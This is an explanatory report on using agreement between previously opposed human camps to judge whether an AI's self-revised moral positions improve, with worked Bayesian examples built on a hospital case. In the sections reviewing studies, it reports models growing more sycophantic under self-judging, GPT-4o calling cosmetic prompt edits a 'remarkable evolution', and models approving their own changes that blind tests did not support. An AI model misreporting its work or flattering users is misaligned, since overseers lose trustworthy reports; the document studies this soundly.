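# Agreement between opposed moral camps as a test of AI moral revision

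## What the test asks of a self-revising AI

People increasingly take moral questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models' answers change over time. Usually a company changes them by training a new version, but a model can also do part of this itself by criticising a position it has taken, writing a different one, and continuing from there. Each change from an earlier moral position to a later one is called a revision. When an AI system repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own moral positions, the process is called a revision loop.

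Nobody has a set of known correct answers for checking whether an AI's revision of its moral position is an improvement. The cross-camp test is one proposal for judging revisions without one. People who disagreed with each other about morality before they saw the revision compare the old position with the new one, and the revision counts as an improvement only if each of the opposed groups finds it better.

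Suppose a hospital lets a model advise staff and relatives when a patient is dying and has not been told. The model currently advises leaving the matter to the doctor in charge. Some people hold that the patient has a right to know, while others hold that her family may shield her from the news. During a revision loop, the model produces three possible replacements for its advice: "always tell", "ask the patient first how much she wants to know", and "tell the family first unless the patient has objected".

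### One round of the loop

Each round of revision starts from the model's current position. The model first drafts an answer to a case. For example, a son writes that his mother has weeks to live and asks whether anyone has to tell her, and the model replies that the doctor should decide. The model then criticises its draft, often following a very general instruction such as "check that the answer is fair to everyone involved", and finds that the draft gives the mother no part in the decision. It rewrites the answer to say that the patient should always be told. The last step is adoption, which means deciding whether the rewrite replaces the old position. In a loop with no outside judges, the same model decides by reading both versions and picking one. Its choice becomes the starting point of the next round. A mistake at adoption therefore does more damage than one bad answer, because the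 model will criticise its later drafts from the mistaken position.

A loop that rewrites computer code can run the code to see whether it works, but a moral position can't be tested that way. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) identify the lack of any rule-based check on ethical justifications as an obstacle to training models in moral argument. Their own method gives an idea of how far a mechanical check can go. They had a model extract 185 conflicts between duties from four nineteenth-century novels and passed them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. In 156 cases, the solver confirmed that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This establishes that the dilemma is real but not which duty should give way, because the encoding treats each duty as absolute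 and cannot rank them. In the case of the dying patient, a solver could confirm what both sides already know, that nobody can both tell her the news and keep it from her.

Without a check, an onlooker sees only that the model's position has changed. The change is an improvement if the new position is better, and moral drift if it is worse or merely different. Parochial drift is moral drift toward what one camp, culture or period happens to favour. Suppose that most of the model's training text came from places where doctors routinely tell patients everything. The loop might then move the model in small steps from "leave it to the doctor" to "always tell". The model would rate every step as progress, and engineers who grew up with the same custom probably would too. If patients do have a right to know, these steps are an improvement, so their direction alone does not show whether they are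 drift.

### Why the model cannot vouch for its own revisions

If a model approves its own revisions, the belief that produced a bad rewrite is still in place when the model judges it, and asking again relies on the same belief. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that by-products of the loop, such as settling down or growing more consistent, track improvement closely enough to replace an outside check.

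Repeated self-revision can settle on a bad result, and where it settles depends on the instructions. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a model to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds, which they count as a strength of the method. When they gave immoral instructions instead, the model also settled, but its internal activations showed more toxicity than with no correcting instruction at all. Inserting an immoral instruction at rounds two, five and eight of an otherwise well-meant run pushed the activations toward toxicity at once. The tests with immoral instructions covered only one small model, and toxic language is some way from a considered moral position.

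De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied consistency. They assumed that a model that argues well will come to judge well, so they rewarded good arguments and let the model itself decide which ones were good. They paired each of their 156 dilemmas with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each pairing. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, since a model's preference can depend on which text comes first. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward, and training made the model more likely to write similar ones. The untrained model was a respectable judge. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it gave a stable verdict about two-thirds of the time, and those verdicts matched the human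 raters' preference 78.5% of the time.

Training made the model more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve. On ambiguous moral dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. On a set of fables, where the task is to pick the right moral out of five, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. On posts from people seeking advice, the rate of moral sycophancy, meaning how often the model sided with the narrator no matter which party to the quarrel was narrating, was practically unchanged, at 45.3% before training and 44.0% after. The model also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. It had largely learned a style, using "must" and "should" more and "because" and "though" less.

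The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will take the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. On this account, if a son writes that the truth would destroy his mother, the model will firmly advise him to keep quiet, and if his sister writes that their mother deserves the truth, it will advise her just as firmly to speak.

This evidence is limited. The experiment used one small model and trained each version of the set-up only once, though the same split between steadiness and judgment appeared in the main run and both variants. Each fable has a single approved moral, which is a weak proxy for moral truth. Because no run used a separate, fixed judge, it is unclear whether self-judging caused the result or any judge of argument quality would have produced it. Even so, someone who watched only the flip rate would have concluded that the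 model's moral judgment was improving.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to a full revision loop. Six models each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a replacement, tried the draft in test conversations and wrote up the results. It then committed the draft, dropped it, or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in others it was told to become happier, and in the rest it was told to become better and had to work out for itself what "better" meant. Each model completed three runs under each condition, for 54 runs in total.

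Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds. Halfway through, GPT-4o described a new version in a note as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethical innovation, but the edit had swapped adjectives and section labels ("Adaptive" became "Dynamic") and kept the same eight sections.

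To test whether the committed changes were improvements, Stroganov used test questions that the models had set themselves in the runs that instructed them to become better. Each model answered these questions again under the old prompt and under its replacement. The same model, running under the old prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which was which. It saw them in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro, the sixth model, was no longer available by then.

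| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The model that made each change in this sample had approved it, but the new prompt won only 18 of the 76 comparisons. Claude Opus seems to have done much better than the other models, but most of its wins came from the first commit, where the new prompt was compared with an empty one. The later edits by the two Claude models yielded six comparisons, which split two, two and two. In 631 notes justifying or evaluating their changes, the models never mentioned that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance.

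The bare model, judging without any prompt, ranked the five models in the same way as the judge with the old prompt, so the old prompt probably did not bias the ranking against change. A more serious weakness is that both judges were the model under study. The audit can therefore show that a model fails to find improvement in its own work when it judges blind, but not whether the answers got better or worse. The prompts were also general instructions with only some moral content, and the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may examine their edits more carefully.

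Another of Stroganov's results bears on parochial drift. He compared the values named in the final prompts of the five models he could check with the values each model professed when simply asked, outside the loop. Every model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. The margins are small, and the measure, a count of shared value words, is coarse. Still, this is what one would expect if a model left to revise itself mostly restates the values it got from training. In that case, a model whose training leaned toward one side on the dying patient would tend to finish on that side.

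### The rule

So the approval has to come from judges who do not share the model's starting point. They had better not all share one another's either, since a group from one side would approve parochial drift toward that side as readily as the model does. A judge here is a person who compares the old position with the revised one, and the panel is all the judges in one run of the test. A camp is a group of judges who answered moral questions alike, and unlike another group, before anyone showed them the revision. The position against which they compare the revision is the baseline; in the hospital case it is "leave it to the doctor". The cross-camp test is then a single rule:

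*A revision counts as an improvement on the baseline only if each of the previously opposed camps judges it better than the baseline.*

Because the rule requires agreement from each camp, its result can differ from that of a simple majority vote. Imagine a panel of 100, with 70 people who believe in the patient's right to know and 30 who would let the family shield her. Suppose "always tell" wins 66 votes in the larger camp and two in the smaller, while "ask the patient first" wins 48 and 20. Both have 68 votes in total, but if a camp's judgment is that of most of its members, only "ask the patient first" passes. "Tell the family first unless the patient has objected" might get 15 and 27, and would fail because it lacks a majority in the larger camp. These numbers are invented, and real judges might vote differently. For example, a member of the shielding camp might object to "ask the patient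 first" because the question itself gives the news away.

"Previously" matters because anyone can find two groups that agree by sorting people according to how they voted. "Better" means that the camps need not agree about what is right. A judge who believes in the right to know can think "always tell" is the best policy and still prefer asking the patient to leaving the decision to the doctor.

Bridging, the idea of looking for approval across a divide, comes from social media. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, objected to feeds that rank posts by expected engagement, because they reward people for stirring up conflict. He proposed ranking posts higher when they lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. He listed early examples including Birdwatch, Twitter's trial of the system now called Community Notes, and two tools for large consultations,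 Polis in Taiwan and Remesh in Libya. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea from ranking to online consultation and citizens' assemblies, and counted large language models among the systems that steer people's attention.

Applying bridging to how a model revises its own moral positions changes the purpose of the agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn want mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say explicitly that they do not want everyone to believe the same things. The cross-camp test instead treats approval from both sides as evidence that a position has improved, which is a much stronger claim. There is some precedent in research Ovadya cites, in which the ratings of enough Birdwatch users came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. But fact-checkers can look things up, and there is no comparable record for checking the panel's judgment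 on whether to tell a dying woman the truth.

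## How much agreement between opponents proves

Without a record of that kind, anyone who relies on a panel's approval has to reason from how much more readily the camps approve good revisions (improvements on the baseline) than bad ones (moral drift). The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the revision is good than if it is bad. If a camp approves good and bad revisions equally often, the ratio is 1 and its approval is no evidence that a revision is good.

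### Two camps and 2,000 revisions

Suppose 25% of the revisions a loop proposes are good. Camp A believes a dying patient has a right to know, and camp B would let her family keep the truth from her. A revision passes when a majority of each camp accepts it. Camp A accepts good revisions with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.5. Camp B accepts good ones with probability 0.5 and bad ones with probability 0.1. These figures, and the variations on them below, are invented only to show the arithmetic.

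Of 2,000 revisions, 500 are good and 1,500 are bad. Camp A accepts 400 of the good ones and 750 of the bad ones, so 35% of the revisions it accepts are good. Camp B then accepts half of those good revisions and a tenth of the bad ones. That leaves 200 good revisions and 75 bad ones, so 73% of the revisions both camps accept are good.

The ratios give the same result faster. Camp A's ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, and camp B's is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. Their product is 8. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, the odds that a revision is good are multiplied by 8. A 25% chance is odds of one to three, which become eight to three, or about 73%.

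The share of revisions that are good to begin with matters as much as the ratio. If only one in twenty is good, passing a test with a ratio of 8 raises the chance that a revision is good from 5% to 30%, so most of the revisions that pass are still bad. If half are good, passing raises the chance to 89%. Failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it. Of the 1,725 revisions that fail in the example, 300 are good, so failing lowers the chance only from 25% to 17%.

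### Why the reluctant camp does most of the work

Camp B's approval alone would raise the probability that a revision is good from 25% to 63%, while camp A's alone would raise it to 35%. Together, the two approvals double the odds about three times, and B's approval accounts for 2.3 of those doublings. Because A accepts half of all bad revisions, its approval could at most double the odds (1 divided by 0.5), even if it accepted every good one. B accepts only one bad revision in ten, so on the same assumption its approval could multiply the odds by 10.

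A camp's reluctance makes its approval stronger evidence only if the camp rejects bad revisions more often than good ones. A camp that rejects nine in ten revisions regardless of quality has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a camp that approves everything. Which camp is reluctant also depends on the revision. If the model proposes "always tell", approval from the camp that favors shielding patients counts most. If it proposes "tell the family first unless the patient has objected", the reluctant camp is the one that believes in the patient's right to know.

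Political scientists have made a similar argument about leaders and their advisers. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker who takes imperfect advice. He showed that she is sometimes best off consulting sources that share her own leaning, even if biased advice is neither cheaper nor more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this model to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, such as a hawk advising against a war, the leader learns something about the dangers of a proposal that a neutral adviser could not have told her. Camp B's approval of a step toward openness is informative for the same reason.

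*Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) models the idea mathematically. In the model, a newspaper receives a noisy signal of how much better one candidate is than the other, and endorses the Democrat if the signal clears a bar. A right-leaning newspaper sets a higher bar than a left-leaning one. Readers know roughly where each bar is, so they are moved further when a right-leaning newspaper endorses the Democrat. The model assumes bell-shaped distributions, which imply that an endorsement from a newspaper whose bar is one standard deviation above neutral shifts a reader's estimate about five times as far as one from a newspaper whose bar is one standard deviation below.

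They then looked for the effect in survey data on about 32,000 newspaper readers around the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, comparing readers interviewed before and after their paper's endorsement. Readers moved toward the candidate their paper endorsed, more so when the endorsement went against the paper's leaning and hardly at all when an extremely biased paper backed its usual side. *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), an article in the Brown Daily Herald, the student newspaper of Knight's university, gives the shift as less than 1% after an unsurprising endorsement and up to 3% after a surprising one. So people do give more weight to approval that goes against the endorser's usual leaning. The survey data can't show whether the papers that endorsed against their leaning were right about the candidates.

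The newspaper model also separates two qualities that the invented figures for camp B combine. B sets a higher bar than A and judges quality a little more accurately. If B judged quality only as well as A does, but set its bar high enough to accept just a tenth of the bad revisions, it would accept only about a third of the good ones. The ratio of those acceptance rates, good to bad, would be 3.3 instead of 5, and a pass would raise 25% to 64%. Most of B's value therefore comes from strictness. This is fortunate, because we can tell from a camp's past answers that it is strict on some question, but nobody has a way to measure how accurately it judges moral quality.

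### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the camps' verdicts are independent given whether the revision is good. Among bad revisions, A's acceptance must not make B's more likely, and the same must be true among good ones. The camps may still agree often, as long as only the quality of the revisions makes them agree.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, examined this condition for a layperson who cannot follow a dispute between experts and is tempted to count heads. In terms of camps, his result is that B's approval, coming after A's, multiplies the odds by

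P(B accepts, given that A accepts and the revision is good) ÷ P(B accepts, given that A accepts and the revision is bad).

If B accepts whatever A accepts, both probabilities are 1 and B's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that reaches someone from four people who all heard it from the same source. B's agreement also adds nothing if B goes along with A 80% of the time, or 40%, but does so equally often for good and bad revisions, because the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. B's agreement can be evidence even if B isn't fully independent, as long as B is more likely to follow A when A is right.

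Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person may have reached the belief by a separate route, as when two people witness the same event from different windows. Or she may have heard the other's reasons, looked for objections he never considered, and found that they fail. The cross-camp test requires prior disagreement to make the first kind of independence plausible, since people who have disagreed with another camp on moral questions probably do not take their verdicts from it. The philosopher Zach Barnett ties the value of agreement to whether one should have expected it. When someone can predict with certainty that two thinkers will agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. By that measure, approval from two camps that had always voted together would count as one approval, even if they called themselves opponents.

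Past disagreement still does not prove independence on the question at hand. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume independence until they have a reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because two people who work in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party, even when neither influences the other. The worry is at least as strong for a moral panel, since two camps that disagree about end-of-life questions may still share schools, laws and television.

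*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. An exception might arise when a follower chose his guru with care, because his choice is some evidence about the guru even if he repeats every word afterwards. This probably makes little difference for moral camps, since many people get theirs from their families without comparing several first.

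Agreement between opposed camps can also be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones. Suppose that four in five bad revisions lean A's way, and that A accepts 60% of these and B only 5%. The remaining fifth lean B's way, and of these A accepts 10% and B 30%. Across all bad revisions, A still accepts half and B a tenth. But the two camps now tend to accept different bad revisions, so only 3% get past both, compared with 5% under independence. The likelihood ratio rises from 8 to about 13, and passing both camps raises the probability that a revision is good from 25% to 82%. This is the best argument for choosing judges who are opposed and not merely unconnected, at least if most of what goes wrong in a revision loop is parochial drift.

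### When both camps make the same mistake

Agreement between the camps is weaker evidence that a revision is good when every camp on the panel makes the same moral mistake, such as giving too little weight to the wishes of the very old. Suppose that one bad revision in five contains such a shared error, that each camp accepts these revisions with probability 0.9, and that the camps treat all other revisions as before. Of the 1,500 bad revisions, 300 now contain the error, and 243 of these pass both camps. Another 60 pass from the remaining 1,200, for a total of 303. Since 200 good revisions still pass, the chance that a passed revision is good falls from 73% to 40%. Good revisions were 8 times as likely as bad ones to pass, and now they are about twice as likely.

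The size of the loss depends on how common such revisions are:

| Bad revisions that flatter a shared error | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passed revision is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 70% |
| 1 in 20 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.0 | 40% |

With one in five, camp B's approval alone would raise the chance to 39%, so A's approval adds almost nothing. Adding another strict camp can make matters worse. Suppose that camp C has B's habits and B's share in the error. If all verdicts were independent, a pass from the three camps would have a ratio of 40 and would raise 25% to 93%. With the shared error, it raises 25% to only 31%, less than a pass from two camps does. C turns down half of the good revisions that A and B let through, but only a tenth of the ones that flatter the shared error, so most of the revisions it removes are good.

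Opposed camps can agree on a mistake even when their biases differ. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller draws on an exchange between two other philosophers about scientific agreement. Tucker argued that shared knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members are too mixed for any common interest or ideology to account for their agreement. Solomon argued that different biases often push different people to the same conclusion. Miller sides with Solomon on this point. For some thirty years from the 1950s, most doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Separate pressures on different people favoured this mistake. An eminent researcher had seemingly refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little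 reason to prefer a single course of antibiotics to a lifetime of antacids.

Tucker might reply that if there are enough separate biases, they are very unlikely to line up. Miller answers that this holds only for complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of holding a belief, it is very unlikely that all of them hold it, but almost certain that more than 90 do. The same applies to the cross-camp test, where a camp accepts a revision as soon as most of its members prefer it, so a few judges who see that a revision is mistaken will not stop it.

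### Why more judges do not repair this

A larger panel looks like an obvious cure, and it is a cure for random noise. Suppose that each judge gives a revision a score equal to its true quality plus some error, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of n scores then has an error whose variance is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times that of a single judge. Turning this fraction over gives the effective number of judges, which is how many fully independent judges would produce an equally precise average:

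effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges, r, is 0.3, then 100 judges count as 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3 independent ones, and 1,000 judges count as 1,000 ÷ 300.7, also about 3.3. The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however many judges join.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
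| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Few people reading a panel's answers would notice a correlation of 0.1 between judges, but it makes 1,000 judges only about as informative as ten independent ones. The correlation within a camp is probably much higher, because its members answer alike.

The way judges are divided into camps matters more than their number. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each camp and none between camps, two camps of 50 judges together count as 6.4 independent judges, about twice as many as a panel of 100 with the same correlation throughout. Ten camps of ten together count as 27. These gains disappear if the camps share an error, because errors are then correlated between camps too.

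Using more judges gives a more accurate measure of what a camp thinks. If a camp is evenly split on a revision, the share of 50 randomly drawn judges who prefer it will typically be about seven percentage points off the camp's true figure. With 500 judges, the typical error is about two points. That difference can decide whether the revision passes when a camp splits 52 to 48. But the camp's opinion may still be wrong, however accurately it is measured.

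### Agreement for opposed reasons

The arithmetic does not depend on why the judges approve. People in opposed camps will often approve for opposed reasons, and it is unclear whether this makes their agreement stronger or weaker as evidence.

The best-known example comes from American research ethics. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to recommend rules for research on human beings. Its eleven members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists of different faiths and none. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, described the experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). The commissioners largely agreed on what researchers should be allowed to do in particular kinds of case. When they explained why, each appealed to the principles of his or her own tradition, and they disagreed. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people are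 more certain of their verdicts on cases than of the theories they use to justify them.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. When someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, the answer was that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. Maritain thought that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, and he expected his opponents to think the same of theirs. In his view, they agreed about what people should do, and they neither needed nor could reach a shared account of the world.

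On one view, agreement is more impressive when people reach it for different reasons, because a flaw in one line of reasoning does not affect the other. Miller makes this point with microscopes. When instruments that work in different ways show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably real and not an artefact of the instrument. The shielding camp might like "ask the patient first" because it lets a frightened woman decline the news, while the other camp likes it because nobody can keep the news from her against her will. Both reasons can be sound, and together they support the verdict better than either does alone.

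But sometimes the reasons contradict each other. Suppose camp A approves of asking because it believes nearly every patient will choose to hear the truth, while camp B approves because it believes nearly every patient will choose not to. At least one camp is wrong about the facts and would withdraw its approval if it learned how patients really choose. Counting votes cannot distinguish this from the harmless case, so someone running the test would have to ask the judges for their reasons.

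Opposed camps may also approve different things under the same words. Miller cites the consensus document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. One scholar attributes its success partly to terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" that each delegation could interpret in its own way. For this reason, Miller's first condition for a consensus that rests on knowledge is that the parties share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing to the same thing. His other two conditions are that varied lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and that the people who agree are socially diverse. He illustrates the need for diversity with a thought experiment in which many different kinds of study find that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them.

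A cross-camp panel does well on diversity but badly on shared standards, because the organisers chose camps whose standards differ. Miller also agrees with another philosopher, Fuller, that agreement in a survey of strangers cannot amount to knowledge, since the respondents may have understood the question differently and a new wording might have changed the result. This is a serious objection to the claim that a panel knows a revision to be better, but a weaker one to the claim that a pass raises the odds that the revision is good. A pass raises those odds as long as the panel is more likely to approve a good revision than one that isn't. A vague question lowers the ratio of those two probabilities, but not necessarily to 1.

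Unlike the members of such a panel, the commission's members were far from independent of one another, because they met monthly for nearly four years. Miller thinks that Goldman's emphasis on separate routes undervalues this sort of work, because people who criticise each other's arguments can end up with better-founded views than any of them would have reached alone. But deliberation can also hide disagreement. In 1956 leading American geneticists published a joint report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that concealed serious disagreement about safe doses, partly because they feared that a divided front would let physicists claim the subject. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a long discussion has improved the members' views or hidden their differences.

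Maritain's example also falls short of full agreement. Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration and none voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. These governments had strong reasons to dislike parts of the list, so their approval would have affected the likelihood ratio most.

### Three readings of a pass

So far, this report has treated a pass as evidence that the revision is better than the baseline. This is the strongest reading of a pass, and it needs the most assumptions. There must be a fact about which position is better that does not depend on the panel's vote. The camps' approval must depend at least partly on that fact, and their shared errors must be rare enough not to swamp its effect. The best argument for this reading is that opposed camps tend to make different mistakes, so few bad revisions would win approval from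 both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes a similar argument from history by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Torture, slavery, war, capital punishment and colonialism have declined sharply over recent centuries, in a coherent shift toward liberal morality. Huemer infers that the liberal values behind the shift are true, since their truth would best explain it. Goldman's question about followers applies here too. If countries copied one another, or if growing wealth pushed them all the same way, their convergence is much weaker evidence than if each had changed independently. A further problem, which arises for shared errors in general, is whether evolution and history could explain such agreement without any moral truth.

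This reading does not strictly need moral facts independent of human beings. According to the Encyclopedia, Philip Kitcher thinks the justified answer to a moral problem is the one everybody affected would endorse if they discussed it with full information and mutual sympathy. If he is right, the approval of real camps is an imperfect sample of the endorsement that makes an answer justified, because real judges have limited information and often limited sympathy.

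A harder problem is that nobody can measure the 0.8 and the 0.1, because that would take a set of revisions already known to be good or bad. An organiser could test whether the camps approve of changes that almost everybody now accepts as progress, such as the abolition of slavery. But the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who proposed judging moral progress by such paradigm cases, concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Shared errors stay hidden in cases on which everyone agrees, so an organiser who calibrated the camps this way would get too high a ratio, closer to 8 than to 2.

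A pass may instead show only that no single camp has prevailed. This reading requires no assumption about moral truth, but it does assume that the members of each camp vote according to their own values and that the camps are divided along the line on which the model might drift. The strongest argument for it is that drift toward one camp's values is the failure a revision loop most needs to guard against. Stroganov's results suggest that a model whose training leaned toward one side will tend to keep leaning that way, and the other camp is well placed to notice.

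In the invented figures, one bad revision in five fits an error that both camps make, and 503 revisions pass, of which 200 are good. A pass therefore gives only 40% confidence that a revision is good. It is quite strong evidence, however, that the revision is not parochial drift toward one camp. Of the 303 bad revisions that pass, 243 fit the shared error and so don't favor either camp. Drift toward camp A or camp B can account for at most the other 60, or about one pass in eight.

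Agreement between opposed camps protects only against biases that at least one of them would object to. If both camps come from the same country, their joint approval cannot reveal drift toward that country's habits, since neither is in a position to object to them. On the modest reading, the only reason agreement gives for adopting a revision is that neither side captured it, and a revision that favors neither side can still be bad.

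The remaining possibility is to treat passing the test as grounds for legitimacy, meaning that the people who have to live with the model's advice have been given terms they can accept. This is closest to what John Rawls calls an overlapping consensus in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls counts only reasonable outlooks. He doesn't claim that the principles are true, only that they are fit to govern people who will go on disagreeing about deeper questions.

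If both camps approve for the same reason, or because of the same influence, their agreement loses much of its value as evidence but may lose none as a ground for legitimacy. In an overlapping consensus, the camps agree for opposed reasons of the kind Maritain described. The hospital case fits this reading well because the hospital must have some policy on telling patients, and families from both camps will face that policy at a very hard time. If both camps have accepted "ask the patient first", staff can tell an angry relative that people who think as he does preferred it to the previous policy. They could not say this about "always tell", even if it were the correct view.

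Agreement between opposed judges can show that a policy is legitimate only if the judges can stand in for the patients and relatives whom it binds, and only if their acceptance is sincere. Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to win. A vote could reflect either. The judges also only compare the policy with the baseline, and Rawls would want something closer to endorsement. His theory concerns the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to what a chatbot says at a bedside requires a further argument.

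Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that the designers of an AI system cannot avoid moral commitments of their own by combining other people's judgments. Doing so only moves those commitments elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. This problem affects all three readings but is most serious here. In the cross-camp test, much of the moral choice lies in picking the panel. Someone who decides that the relevant camps are the right-to-know camp and the shielding camp, and leaves out, say, people who think the decision belongs to a religious authority, has already decided whose acceptance the hospital needs.

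## Choosing the camps and showing that they disagreed

Whoever sorts the judges into camps can decide the outcome of the test without changing any votes. Suppose 100 judges compare "ask the patient first" with the baseline, and 60 prefer it. An organiser who sorts them afterwards could make two groups of 50, each with 30 supporters and 20 opponents, and report a pass. The same organiser could instead put 50 supporters in one group and the other ten with the 40 opponents, and report a failure. Few organisers would sort judges by their votes, but judges also differ in age, region, religion, income and party. With that many traits to choose from, an organiser who badly wants a pass can probably find a division that gives one.

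### Sorting the judges first

To rule this out, the organiser has to fix the camps before any judge reads the revision. That means writing down the questions that will sort the judges, the rule for assigning judges to camps based on their answers, and what happens to people who fall in between. In the hospital case, the questions might ask whether a doctor may keep a prognosis from a patient because her son requests it, or whether a daughter wrongs her mother by hiding bad news from her. The questions should not mention any of the model's proposed replacements, because a judge who has just read "ask the patient first" and liked it may adjust her other answers to fit. Her camp would then depend partly on her verdict.

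The questions used to sort people into camps also have to concern the matter at issue. Suppose the organiser sorts people by their views on tax, and most people in both tax camps believe in the patient's right to know. Both camps then behave like camp A in the earlier example, which accepts 80% of good revisions and 50% of bad ones. If their verdicts were independent, two approvals would raise the chance that a revision is good from 25% to 46%, compared with 73% when camps A and B both approve. But the tax camps would probably approve for the same reason, so the second approval might leave the chance at 35%, the same as after one approval.

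If an organiser sorts people into camps by their answers to a set of questions, the camps will differ on those questions even if everybody answered by tossing a coin. To avoid this, the organiser can sort people on half the questions and compare the camps on the other half. If 75% of one camp and 30% of the other would let a family hide the news, and that question played no part in the sorting, the disagreement is real. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the organiser has not found two opposed camps.

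### Camps named in advance

The most direct way to get opposed camps is to name them. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe doing this in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, and used Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers.

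The organisers used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and a two-way division would have marginalised them. For each statement, the organisers reported the level of support in the group that supported it least, so that a larger group could not outvote a smaller one. Five joint demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, received at least 90% support in every group.

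Members of a named camp recognise its label, outsiders can argue about whether the list of camps is complete, and nobody changes camp because of how they vote or which program counts the votes. These advantages matter most if the organisers want a pass to make a policy legitimate, since people are more likely to accept a result if they can see which side spoke for them.

Groups with opposing names may still agree on a lot, though. The participants had all chosen to work for peace, and before the joint dialogue each group met separately to set out its values and its "red lines", meaning actions it considered unacceptable. These already matched to a large extent. All three groups named peace, equality and human life as values. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls from the other side for forced displacement, and the Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians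 among the things they would not do themselves. These matches helped to restore trust, which was the diplomatic purpose of the separate meetings. They also show that part of the agreement in the joint vote was there from the start, so 90% support across the groups is less surprising than their names suggest.

Organisers may also overestimate how opposed the camps are. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an overview from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, points out that people in polarised places tend to think the other side is more extreme than it is. An organiser who picks camps by reputation will make the same mistake unless he also asks the sorting questions.

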